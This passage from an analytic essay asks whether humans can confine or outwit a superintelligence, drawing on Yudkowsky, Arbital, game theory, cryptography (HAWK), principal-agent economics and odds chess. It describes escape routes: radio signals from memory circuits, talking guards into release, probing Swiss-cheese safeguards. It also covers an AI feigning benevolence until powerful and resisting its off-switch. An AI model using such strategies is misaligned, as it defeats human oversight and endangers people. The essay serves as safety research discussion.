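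Even a designer who thinks a prison has a 70% chance of holding has good reason to want an AI that doesn't need one, so the argument doesn't depend on showing that a superintelligence would escape from every prison. For the same reason, Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such a method might work very well for a while, but he expected it to fail completely in the long run.

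However, a safety margin makes the design problem harder. Yudkowsky admitted that designers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible, but he advised them not to give up too soon, because the margin might add less difficulty than they expected. Much of the case depends on that guess, because if a reliably benevolent AI is far harder to build than a good prison, an engineer's caution could favour the prison.

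The assumption was a forecast as well as a safety margin. In the next section of the book, Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured one extremely powerful AI arising very quickly because he thought this was the most likely outcome. Readers can accept his advice about design without accepting the forecast, but then they have grounds to say only that a prison might fail, not that it would.

### The adversarial attitude

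Yudkowsky used the term "adversarial attitude" for treating an AI as an opponent to be restrained. He thought people fell into it because evolution had given them instincts for dealing with other people. They imagined AIs as slaves who might revolt or allies who might betray them, and planned accordingly. But resentment of a master is a complicated product of human evolution, and he saw no reason for it to appear in a computer program by accident. He thought an AI might still exterminate humanity, but not out of humanlike resentment.

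Designers with this attitude add layer upon layer of safeguards against events that could happen only long after the AI began to go wrong. Yudkowsky wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," so he thought this was the wrong stage to focus on.

He used almost the same words when asked how to stop an AI that can rewrite itself from changing its goals. He answered that the designer doesn't stop it, but builds an AI that sees harmful changes to its goals as undesirable. Gandhi, for example, could have decided to become evil, but his own philosophy gave him no reason to.

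A separate argument also supports this answer, and it would hold even if the AI were no smarter than its programmers. To an AI that can inspect and replace its own code, a line of code is only evidence of what a programmer once wanted. Yudkowsky gave the example of a craving for ice cream. Writing the craving into the source code would work only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the keyboard would also work. Likewise, the AI can delete any rule it sees no reason to keep. The argument is much weaker for an AI that can't edit itself.

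Yudkowsky still supported safeguards. He expected a young AI to be less trustworthy than a human because it would be new and untested, and he thought a Friendly AI would agree. Stray radiation might flip a bit in its memory and turn it into something it would previously have considered dangerous, so it would want protection against this and would help build it. A safeguard that slightly hampers a Friendly AI but greatly hampers an unfriendly one is worth having if the risk of such a change is significant, and a Friendly AI could see this as well as a human could.

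One of his proposals was a flight recorder, which would write a readable version of the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI couldn't alter. If the AI ever decided to hide something, the recorder would store that decision before the hiding began. The recorder is a barrier like any other once the AI has turned hostile, but a capable AI would have helped to design it while still wanting it to work, so the designers would not have relied only on their own imaginations.

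But an AI that was only pretending to be Friendly could help to build a flawed recorder. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because people would otherwise destroy it and so prevent it from pursuing its goals. Cooperative safeguards therefore protect much better against later corruption than against an AI that was never Friendly.

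### How chess came into it

The 2001 passages on safeguards contain no argument from chess. The book mentions Kasparov in its review of the advantages of AI, but only to illustrate what extra computing power could add to a mind.

The book does discuss unpredictability, but for a different purpose. Near the end, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity has "a core of unknowability" and that people might be as unable to anticipate some of its problems as a dog would be to anticipate a stock exchange. He took this as a reason to build a Friendly AI, which could deal with those problems at least as well as a human would, and as altruistically. He said he wasn't trying to create a predictable tool.

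Yudkowsky set out the Kasparov argument in 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*. The essay closes with his hope of learning to predict the results of a Friendly AI especially precisely, without predicting its actions. It doesn't mention prisons or safeguards. Two years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues made a similar point about Deep Blue: inspecting the program can't tell you that it will beat Kasparov, but it might show you that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. They concluded that designers may be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do even when they can't guarantee that it will succeed. They saw the task as finding, among all the minds that people could build, an AI that prefers to be Friendly. They rejected adding "an extra conscience module" to hold back an AI with other preferences.

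For some years the chess argument served mainly to encourage people who wanted to build a benevolent AI. It works equally well as a warning, because designers facing a hostile superintelligence may be in the same position as a weak player facing Kasparov.

### The non-adversarial principle

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes a design rule that an advanced AI and its operators should never come into conflict. If an AI has an off-switch, designers should begin by asking how to make the AI want the switch to exist, not how armed guards could defend the switch.

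The Arbital entry treats an AI as a search through possible strategies. If designers rely mainly on cutting the cables to keep an AI off the internet, they are hoping that it will search for a way to connect and find nothing. But the AI may consider a kind of strategy they never imagined. For instance, it might vary its use of memory so that the circuits give off mobile-phone signals, or persuade an operator to let it out. The entry adds that neither example would be truly unexpected, because people can already think of any strategy they can write down. Yudkowsky had tested persuasion in role-played experiments, where he played a confined AI and talked some of the volunteers guarding it into letting him out.

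The principle still allows confinement measures such as cutting the cables. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but a meltdown is not part of the plan for running it. In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky called confinement and similar measures "backstops" and advised designers to begin by imagining that they don't exist. If an AI did try to escape, its designers should be astonished and look for the false assumption in their reasoning.

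### Two meanings of "already failed"

According to Arbital, when a computation starts looking for ways to outwit its designers, "the design and methodology has already failed". This could mean that the designers are bound to lose, because they can't list the strategies the AI will consider. It could also mean that they made a mistake earlier, because a well-designed AI would not look for ways to outwit them.

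These are very different claims. If an AI of very modest ability makes a clumsy attempt to disable its off-switch, it has revealed a mistake in its design, even if a technician can easily stop it. That conclusion doesn't depend on the AI being clever, so it doesn't rely on Vingean unpredictability. The mistake also need not lead to a bad outcome. In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, which showed that a good deal had gone wrong, but the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material.

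The claim that the designers are bound to lose needs much more support, including a large gap in intelligence. Yudkowsky makes this stronger claim in his 2001 sentence, where he writes that you have lost, not just that you have made a mistake. The sentence is reasonable in context because he had told designers to assume an AI with nanotechnology and almost unlimited physical power. It is an exaggeration when applied to a weaker AI.

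An AI's opposition reveals a design error, which is a reason to have barriers, though people who accept that there is an error may come to assume that barriers are useless. If a barrier holds for a week and the designers discover in that time that their AI is working against them, it was valuable even if it would have failed in a month.

### The argument step by step

Nobody quoted so far set the argument out formally. It can be reconstructed like this:

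1. The AI has a goal that conflicts with what its designers want, and it is looking for a way past their safeguards.
2. It is far better than they are at finding strategies.
3. There are too many possible strategies for anyone to list.
4. So the AI will consider some strategies that the designers did not foresee.
5. The designers can rely on their scheme only against strategies they foresaw.
6. At least one of the other strategies would work, and the AI can find it and carry it out.
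7. So the AI will probably get past the scheme.
8. The designers could instead build an AI that does not look for a way past.
9. So they should do that, and should not rely on the scheme.

The copying argument supports only step 4, because an unforeseen choice may be harmless or may not work. To conclude that the AI will defeat the scheme, the argument must also assume that the scheme has a flaw the AI can exploit. Long experience of stronger players beating weaker ones supports the equivalent assumption in chess, but the assumption about confinement needs a separate argument.

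The argument also assumes that the AI is opposed to its designers. An opponent, unlike an accident, looks for the weakest point in a defence. A fence with one gap in a mile will stop most lost sheep but very few burglars. The AI doesn't have to hate anyone to count as an opponent. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought indifference was a more plausible danger than malice, since an AI might have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to survive.

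It is much less clear how large the gap in intelligence has to be. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares a powerful AI to a Go player who could give the human champion a two-stone head start and still win. It suggests that such an AI might talk its way out of confinement, or defeat the world's combined armies if it had a machine for making proteins and a 72-hour start. These examples illustrate what a very large gap might mean, but the entry offers no evidence of how large the gap will be.

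A reader of the entry complained that its author alternated between saying that designers should think about extremely powerful agents and saying that most of the difficulty comes from AIs that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. This matters because an AI with uneven abilities might be much better than its guards at writing software but no better at persuasion. Its strategies would then be hard to foresee only in some areas, and designers might be able to put their barriers in the others.

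Whether a domain is rich depends partly on what the AI knows about and can affect. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagined an AI that can't beat a careful human at noughts and crosses. If the AI could turn its circuits into a radio, it might reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. Every game takes place in the real world, so designers who restrict an AI to a narrower domain have to be sure that the AI can't act outside that domain.

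Step 5 fails if the designers have a worst-case guarantee, which is a proof that their defence holds against every strategy in a stated set, because they then don't need to predict which one the AI will choose. A defender of the argument would answer that the set may leave out a strategy. For example, a proof that covers only network cables doesn't rule out radio signals sent from memory circuits.

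Step 8 is the easiest to overlook. A plan's probable failure is not enough reason to reject it, since every other plan might be worse. A patient with only one treatment available may sensibly accept it even if it is unlikely to work. Arbital acknowledges that building an AI that satisfies its principle is "a major open problem".

### Which safety schemes the argument applies to

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts AI safety methods into three kinds. Directing an AI means getting it to want the right thing. Limiting it means getting it not to think or act in areas where its goals aren't yet trustworthy. Opposing it means trying to stop it from succeeding at something harmful that it would do if it could. If someone accidentally connects an AI to the internet, a well-directed AI does something useful there. A limited AI does nothing, because nobody has approved the internet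 as a subject for it to think about. If the designers relied on opposing the AI, it may now be able to do the harm they were trying to prevent.

The argument applies to methods of opposing a superintelligence, most obviously to lists of forbidden actions. When designers forbid one route to a goal, a capable AI tends to take the most similar route that they haven't forbidden. Arbital gives the example of an AI that fetches coffee and has a shutdown button. Shutting down would prevent it from fetching the coffee, so it has a reason to resist. If the designers make it want the button to exist, it still wants nobody to press it. If they make it want people to be able to press the button whenever they wish, it wants them not to wish to. If they make it want to shut down once someone has pressed the button, it builds a second AI beforehand to make sure the coffee still arrives.

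Confinement is vulnerable when it depends on a list of exits. Designers who block the network, the radio and the door are relying on a list, just as designers who write rules are, though the items are physical. It is less clear that the argument applies to a barrier whose strength doesn't depend on how the superintelligence attacks it.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) recommends "defense in depth", which means layering safeguards because any single one may have holes. This is also known as the Swiss cheese approach, because a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. Suppose there are three layers, each stops 99% of possible strategies, and their weaknesses are unrelated. Only one strategy in a million gets through all three, which is excellent protection against an accident. But an AI that can think through ten million strategies and work out which of them the layers would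 stop should find about ten that succeed, and it needs only one. If the same people designed every layer and overlooked the same things, it should find more.

This calculation favors the AI, because it assumes that the AI knows the layers well enough to test strategies without carrying them out. If it has to try them in practice, a failure at the first layer may alert the guards, and the AI will not get ten million attempts. So layers that the AI can't study protect better than layers it can, although keeping them secret from a superintelligence may itself be a plan to outwit it.

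The argument doesn't apply to directing or limiting an AI, because neither involves an AI that is looking for a way past its designers. It also doesn't apply to barriers that designers add as backstops and don't rely on. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky proposed testing what a design relies on by imagining that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the result would be a disaster, the AI was safe only because it was ignorant or weak, and he asked why anyone would write such a program. The test is very demanding, and many people who are good neighbours might fail it, but it quickly shows whether a safety scheme needs the AI to be weak.

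Designers may end up facing an AI that opposes them without having chosen to build one. Arbital compares opposing your own AI to building a toaster with one part that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it down again, and says that everything an AI does is ultimately its designers' choice. Yet the same entry explains that a sufficiently clever search for ways to fetch coffee will, by default, include a search for ways to avoid being switched off, and nobody yet knows how to remove the unwanted search reliably. Limiting what an AI learns is similarly difficult, because the best account of its surroundings includes its shutdown button, and an AI that is good at understanding its surroundings will tend to learn about the button.

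### From "already lost" to a call to stop

Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that if an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, people have lost. Later versions changed both the condition and the consequence, so that on Arbital the design has failed if a computation looks for ways to outwit its designers. The newer wording is easier to defend because it doesn't mention wanting, applies to programs that nobody would call hostile, and makes a weaker claim about the outcome.

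Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he called alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, "too difficult", even when success meant only a significant chance that anyone would survive. He still didn't think the problem was impossible in principle, and imagined that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple methods that worked.

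Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case for a general audience in their book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025). Their argument still rests on Vingean uncertainty, though they use plainer names for it. But the warning is now much broader than in 2001, when Yudkowsky wrote that people would lose if an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly. The book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, because developers grow modern AIs by training them instead of writing them line by line, and so can't choose what the AIs will want.

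In 2001, Yudkowsky argued against "relinquishment", the proposal that humanity should not develop AI. He saw no way to achieve it, and said that anyone hoping to turn the whole world away from computing technology should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, as a test case. He also feared that a ban would give the lead to whichever countries or groups ignored it. His advice had changed by 2025, when he and Soares called for an international halt.

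The halt replaces step 8, the assumption that designers could build a benevolent AI instead. Without that assumption, the rest of the argument is still a reason not to rely on outwitting a superintelligence, but it doesn't include anything better to build. Anyone who accepts both the 2025 pessimism about building a benevolent AI and the 2001 pessimism about getting the world to stop has a strong reason to ask how much a barrier could help.

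## The case that a weaker party can constrain a stronger one

The case against plans to outwit a superintelligence is weakest where designers have a worst-case guarantee, because they then do not need to foresee its strategies. Mathematicians have proved such guarantees for some games and for at least one encryption method.

### Defences that hold against every strategy

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose you settle on a strategy, your opponent finds out what it is, and then makes the reply that hurts you most. Your expected score in that case is what your strategy guarantees. The best guarantee that any strategy offers is the game's maximin value:

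v = max<sub>p</sub> min<sub>q</sub> E(p, q)

Here p is your strategy, q is your opponent's, and E(p, q) is your expected score when you play p against q. Either strategy may involve chance. The inner minimum is your expected score against the cleverest possible opponent, and you find it by working through the possible replies, without predicting what any particular opponent would do.

If a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth one point and a draw half a point, a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time will average 0.5 against rock, because they win, draw and lose equally often. The same is true against paper and scissors, and therefore against any pattern or mixture of the three, so a superintelligence would score no better against this player than any other opponent would.

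No strategy guarantees more than 0.5. Whatever you play, your average over the opponent's three possible replies is exactly 0.5, so if one reply gives you more, another gives you less. If you choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, you average 0.375 against an opponent who always plays paper.

This guarantee requires a source of randomness that the opponent can't read, and it covers only your average result. You still lose a third of the rounds, and your chance of getting through ten without a loss is about 1.7%. A guarantee like this doesn't help if a single loss would be fatal.

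Chess is too large for anyone to have calculated its maximin value, but computers have solved all of the more than 400 trillion positions with seven or fewer pieces on the board, counting the kings. The programs start from checkmates and work backwards, marking each position from which one side can force a win. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and no grandmaster could explain them, but anyone who can look up the moves can use them to beat any opponent.

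A person can win some chess endings without a computer. A player with a king and a rook can always checkmate a lone king. This takes at most sixteen moves with best play, and the slower method that beginners learn also always works. Kasparov would lose to a careful club player if he had the lone king, and so would a superintelligence. If the superintelligence had the rook, you would be certain to lose.

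### A code that no computer can break

The best example of a defence that works regardless of the attacker's intelligence is a cipher called the one-time pad. In work published in 1949, Claude Shannon proved that it is secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power.

The sender and receiver share a key in advance, a string of random letters as long as the message, and use it only once. To encrypt, the sender counts A as 0 and Z as 25 and adds each letter of the key to the corresponding letter of the message, wrapping around to A after Z. The receiver subtracts the key to recover the message.

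Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QXJZMB. The message was ATTACK if the key was QEQZKR, but DEFEND if the key was NTEVZY. There are 26<sup>6</sup> possible keys, about 309 million, and the sender was equally likely to have used any of them. Each possible six-letter message matches exactly one key, so if the eavesdropper tries every key, they end up with a list of every six-letter message and no way to pick out the right one.

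Shannon expressed this as a condition on probabilities:

P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

An eavesdropper who thought an attack was 70% likely before intercepting the text should still think it 70% likely afterwards. More thinking can't help, because the intercepted letters carry no information about the message except its length.

### Moves outside the model

Shannon's proof assumes that the key is random, secret and used only once. In the early 1940s the Soviet Union printed duplicate pages for some of its pads. Subtracting one message from another that used the same key cancels the key, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of nearly 3,000 Soviet messages. They could do this without finding a mistake in the theorem because the duplicate pages violated one of its assumptions. A spy could have violated the secrecy assumption without any mathematics by bribing the clerk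 in charge of the pads.

Yudkowsky's example of a noughts-and-crosses player who gets punched in the face illustrates the same objection, that a clever opponent will look for a move the guarantee doesn't cover. Designers can't prove they have allowed for every such move, because the proof would require a complete and correct description of the world.

The objection is sound, but a guarantee still makes the designers' task much easier. Users of a one-time pad have to make sure that the key is random, that nobody else has a copy and that nobody reuses it. They could still overlook something, but they only have to check their own equipment and staff, which is easier than predicting what a superhuman codebreaker will think of.

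A greater difficulty is that nobody has a comparable proof for confining an AI. The one-time pad works by giving the eavesdropper nothing useful. The equivalent for an AI would be a box that let nothing out, but people confine such a mind because they want its answers, as in Vinge's example of the prisoner in the house. Proving those answers safe would require a mathematical definition of harm, which doesn't exist.

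### The HAWK signature scheme

Many defences described as mathematically secure depend on an unproven assumption. With digital signatures, for example, the signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try secret keys until one fitted, so no scheme of this kind can be as secure as the one-time pad. The designers have to assume that finding the key, or forging a signature without it, would take too long on any realistic computer.

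HAWK is a signature scheme that was meant to withstand quantum computers. It takes a simple lattice, a regular grid of points in more than a thousand dimensions, and disguises it with a secret transformation. The disguised lattice is the public key, and an attacker who worked out the transformation could sign anything.

In *HAWK*, the specification for a digital signature scheme they designed, Bos, Bronchain and colleagues (2025) proved that anyone who can forge signatures can also solve a particular lattice problem. They assumed, but did not prove, that solving this problem and recovering the secret key are both hard, and they warned that cryptographers had only recently begun to rely on these assumptions. They chose the key sizes by estimating how much computation the best attacks they knew would need.

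The American standards institute, NIST, was considering HAWK as a future standard. Experts reviewed it over two years, and in May 2026 it became one of nine schemes to reach the third round. Even then, according to a message quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), NIST described understanding HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge.

One possible line of attack was already public. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could reduce the search for the key to a problem of half the size. They didn't know how to find such a symmetry and concluded that HAWK's security was unaffected.

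In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a cryptographic weakness. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work.

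Straznickas and Weis describe the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The attacker first uses the public key to calculate a second lattice, which has half as many dimensions as the original and contains a vector that reveals the symmetry. The attacker then searches for the shortest vectors in this lattice, and finally uses the right one to construct a key that works as well as the secret one.

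This lowered the estimated number of basic operations needed to recover a key from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> for the smaller of the two versions intended for use, a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, and from 2<sup>288</sup> to 2<sup>182</sup> for the larger. Both new figures are still far beyond any existing computer, but Straznickas and Weis recovered keys for a deliberately weak test version in a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), they explained that the simple repairs, such as doubling its parameters, would make it uncompetitive.

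The designers' proof is still valid after the attack. They had proved that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve the lattice problem, and someone who recovers the key with the new method can do both. The attack disproved the assumption that recovering a key would take as much computation as the best attack known in 2025. Other researchers had given a warning in 2024, when they found a shortcut that solved the original version of the lattice problem, and the designers had to change its definition. The designers also acknowledged that the lattice problem was easy to solve at the key sizes they had chosen. They treated the proof as support for the general design and chose the sizes using their estimates of known attacks.

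To assume that a problem is hard is to predict that opponents won't find a quick way to solve it. The evidence is usually that clever people have tried and failed, which is weak evidence about what a much cleverer mind would find. So a defence against a superintelligence that depends on such an assumption is partly a plan to outwit it, even if the defence comes with a proof. The one-time pad's secrecy doesn't depend on assuming that any problem is hard.

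HAWK was an unusually exposed target. Its co-designer Léo Ducas said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the team had gone "one step too far" for efficiency. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, points out that the attack extended well-known tools and required no fundamentally new mathematics. So the opponent didn't have to be far beyond human ability to find what two years of review had missed. The commentary adds that too few people have studied even the older problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

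### Employing people who know more than you do

People regularly rely on someone who knows more than they do. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, and few investors could do their fund manager's job. Economists call the person who delegates a task the "principal" and the person who does it the "agent", and they have spent decades studying what happens when the two want different things.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, used this research to argue against the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a gradual catastrophe in which AIs become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profits, while people lose influence over society. Hanson replied that this would be an agency failure far worse than any in the economic literature.

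A simple example shows what economists measure. Suppose you hire an agent for a project that will earn you £100 if it succeeds. The project has an 80% chance of success if the agent works hard and 40% otherwise, and the agent regards hard work as a cost of £10. You can see whether the project succeeds but not how hard the agent works, and you can't fine the agent for failure.

You need to offer a bonus of £25 for success, because hard work adds 40 percentage points to the chance of earning it, and 40% of £25 just covers the £10 cost of the work. The agent then expects to receive £20, £10 more than the work costs. Economists call this extra an agency rent. You expect to keep £60. You would keep £70 if you could watch the agent work, and £40 if you paid nothing and got no effort.

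A cleverer agent would not change these figures, because the calculation already assumes an agent who works out its own interests perfectly. Hanson observed that economists typically assume this and find that agency rents are modest. They have found that delegation gets harder when, among other things, agents can hide more of what they do, results are noisier or agents can coordinate more easily. Hanson knew of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal.

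Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It isn't obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable managers, and Hanson suspected the child would be better off. He accepted that relations between people and AIs might be special in some way, but thought anyone who believed this should have to show why.

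Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered him in 2020, after consulting several economists. They noted that most of these models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. In the example above, the agent looks safe because the model gives it only two options, working hard or not. Suppose the agent can also fake the project's success, with no effort, in a way that will eventually cost you £1,000. It would then collect the £25 bonus for certain, which is better than the £10 left over from honest work.

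Yudkowsky worries that an AI will do something its designers never thought of. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the standard models rule out this danger by assumption, so they can't be evidence that it is small. They also searched for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal, and found only two. If economists have hardly ever studied smarter agents, the fact that they haven't found such agents to be more dangerous is only weak evidence that they aren't.

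One reader objected that employers often don't know what their employees could do, and that researchers trying to explain real employment would have noticed if this regularly led to disaster. That is a fair point about ordinary employees, but they have roughly human abilities and work in countries with courts and police.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, had already stressed the importance of institutions. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), he took up Hanson's example of the child ruler and named several child rulers whose guardians or advisers had overthrown them. The future Richard III, official protector of the twelve-year-old Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of the ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because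 they study places where someone punishes serious betrayal.

Advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers as well as children, so a list of deposed children doesn't show that clever advisers are especially dangerous. A commenter pointed out that the useful comparison is between how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones. Neither Hanson nor Armstrong offered figures, so the example both relied on doesn't settle the question.

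Carlier and Davidson also explained why Christiano's catastrophe doesn't require exceptional agency rents. AIs could earn ordinary rents for many years, build up influence, and only later use it against people, just as an employee could spend ordinary wages on a gun and shoot the employer. The economics of employment covers what an agent can extract from a job, but not what the agent does with the proceeds.

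The research may be more useful for designing safeguards than for judging whether people need them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) starts from evidence that AI agents sometimes pursue hidden goals and deceive people, and argues that economists already have the concepts for studying this behavior. This is a reason to use those concepts, but it doesn't offer the reassurance that Hanson does.

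### Intelligence and power

Richard III was able to depose his twelve-year-old nephew because he was a royal duke with armed followers and had the boy in his custody, not because he was cleverer. Carrying out a winning strategy once it has been found depends on resources and position as well as intelligence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a wider argument on this distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They proposed treating AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than a separate species. They argued that the important question about a technology is how it affects power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than people were ten thousand years ago, mostly because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains.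 In a conflict with an AI, people would have those tools, including other AIs.

People who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they focus on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining power. Their methods, which are familiar from other industries, include monitoring AI systems, stopping them automatically when something goes wrong, and giving each one only the access it needs for its task.

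*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the argument in September 2025. Many limits on what an AI can do lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better algorithm doesn't give a program a bank account or the legal authority to run a power station. The guide says that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals is possible, needs no scientific breakthrough and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

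But that confidence rests partly on another premise, that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Readers who think an agent could be far better than any human at choosing actions can accept the distinction between intelligence and power, but they can't simply adopt the conclusion that control is easy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, rejects the claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs and argues that AI's effects may be gradual only at first.

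Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought that in forecasting, unlike in chess, extra calculation soon stops helping and the remaining errors come from events nobody could have foreseen.

The prediction about persuasion matters more here, because a confined AI might try to talk its way out. Even if the prediction is right, it offers limited protection. Yudkowsky, with only human persuasive ability, talked some of his volunteer guards into releasing him, though they had much less at stake than real guards would. A guard who can resist an ordinary prisoner may still give in to the most persuasive human alive, and an AI could be that persuasive without contradicting the prediction.

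Kapoor and Narayanan later clarified, in the essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that their view of jobs is separate from their view of misuse. They expect AI to change employment slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, but they acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations. Their case for safety against misuse therefore depends on whether new abilities help attackers more than defenders, and on society's resilience. They favour many defences spread across society over a single barrier that fails all at once.

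They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same correction applies to an AI acting for itself. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would barely delay a program that could already break into their computers. But it would limit how much of the world the program could control directly, and an attack that has to pass through several independent systems gives people more chances to notice it.

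In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework might eventually need revision, but they couldn't usefully look beyond the world it described. Their argument is strongest for an AI that starts with little access and has to get any more from people who are paying attention. Paying attention gets harder as AIs do more on their own. In another post from May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors acknowledged mounting evidence of AI agents working for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help.

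Unlike the lone king in a chess ending, which can never gain another piece, an AI that does useful work can strengthen its position, because its owners have good reasons to give it more money, more access and less supervision. People who rely on their stronger position to constrain the AI have to stay stronger even as they give it some of their advantages.

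## Whether games are a fair guide to the world

A strong chess player can even up a game against a much weaker opponent by starting without one of their own pieces, which is called giving odds. Chess programs are now strong enough to give odds to grandmasters. Such games show how much a better starting position is worth against a more skilful opponent. People would need to know something similar if they hoped to constrain a superintelligence by keeping more money, access and authority than it has.

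### Grandmasters with an extra piece

Leela Chess Zero is a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers have adapted it to play with pieces missing, and by December 2025 the adapted versions had played more than a million games on the website Lichess, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

An extra knight is normally enough to decide a game between two grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero (2024) reported a match in which the program started without a knight and still beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman easily. Leela Chess Zero (2025) described a similar exhibition against another grandmaster, Awonder Liang. The developers then let the program examine more positions before each move. Larry Kaufman, who helps run the odds games, wrote in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that the program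 then scored 8.5 points out of 9 in fast games against Fabiano Caruana, a former challenger for the world title. Leela Chess Zero (2026) tried a larger handicap, in which the program gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight.

In the table, "3+2" means that each player has three minutes for the game plus two seconds for every move.

| What Leela gave up | Time | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
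|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15+10 | Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | 3+2 | Liang | 6, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Knight, with more search | 3+2 | Players rated 2600 to 2800 on Lichess | 135, 5, 0 | 98% |
| Rook | Mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 90+30 | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Queen for a knight | Mostly 3+0 | Mainly international masters | Over 300 games | Over 86% |

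A large enough gap in skill can make up for a large material disadvantage, but the time limit matters about as much as the missing piece. Liang didn't win any of his ten games at 3+2, but he won one and drew three of the other four games in the exhibition. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games but only 2321 in slow ones.

The grandmasters who faced Leela at rook odds in fast games had an average rating of 2714. By Elo's formula, a player of that strength should score about 25% against an opponent rated 2909 and about 91% against one rated 2321. The 91% is a projection, because Leela's opponents in the slow games were much weaker than grandmasters. If it is roughly right, an extra rook is enough for the best players in the world to beat Leela when they have ninety minutes, but not when they have three.

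The gap in skill that makes defeat near certain therefore depends on how far ahead the weaker side starts and how long it has to think. This favors the guards in Vinge's thought experiment, who can take as long as they like over each piece of the prisoner's advice. It is less comforting for people defending a computer network, where an attack may be over before anyone reads the first alert.

The weaker side also benefits from being able to try again. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess player describes how an opening line some 250 years old defeated the program. Anyone can lose to Leela repeatedly, work out what went wrong and try a better approach, but people who lost outright to a superintelligence would not get another chance.

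### Guessing a stronger player's moves

Chess programs also give a rough measure of how unpredictable superhuman moves are. To detect cheating, analysts compare a player's moves with a strong program's first choice, leaving out memorised openings and positions that one side has already won. Elite grandmasters playing honestly match the program somewhat more than half the time. A grandmaster who guessed that the program would play the move he liked best would therefore be right more often than not.

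As with the expert in the small game, foreseeing most of the choices isn't enough to win. Suppose the grandmaster guesses each move correctly 55% of the time and his guesses are independent. His chance of foreseeing thirty moves in a row is about one in 60 million, and he would lose nearly every game he started on equal terms.

The match rate is an imperfect measure of surprise. Some positions have only one sensible move, such as recapturing a queen, and a beginner could predict it. In others, several moves are equally good, so two equally strong programs may disagree. A better test would count only positions where one move is much better than the rest and is hard to see. Grandmasters would presumably predict fewer moves correctly in those positions, which are the ones that decide games.

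### A flaw in a superhuman Go program

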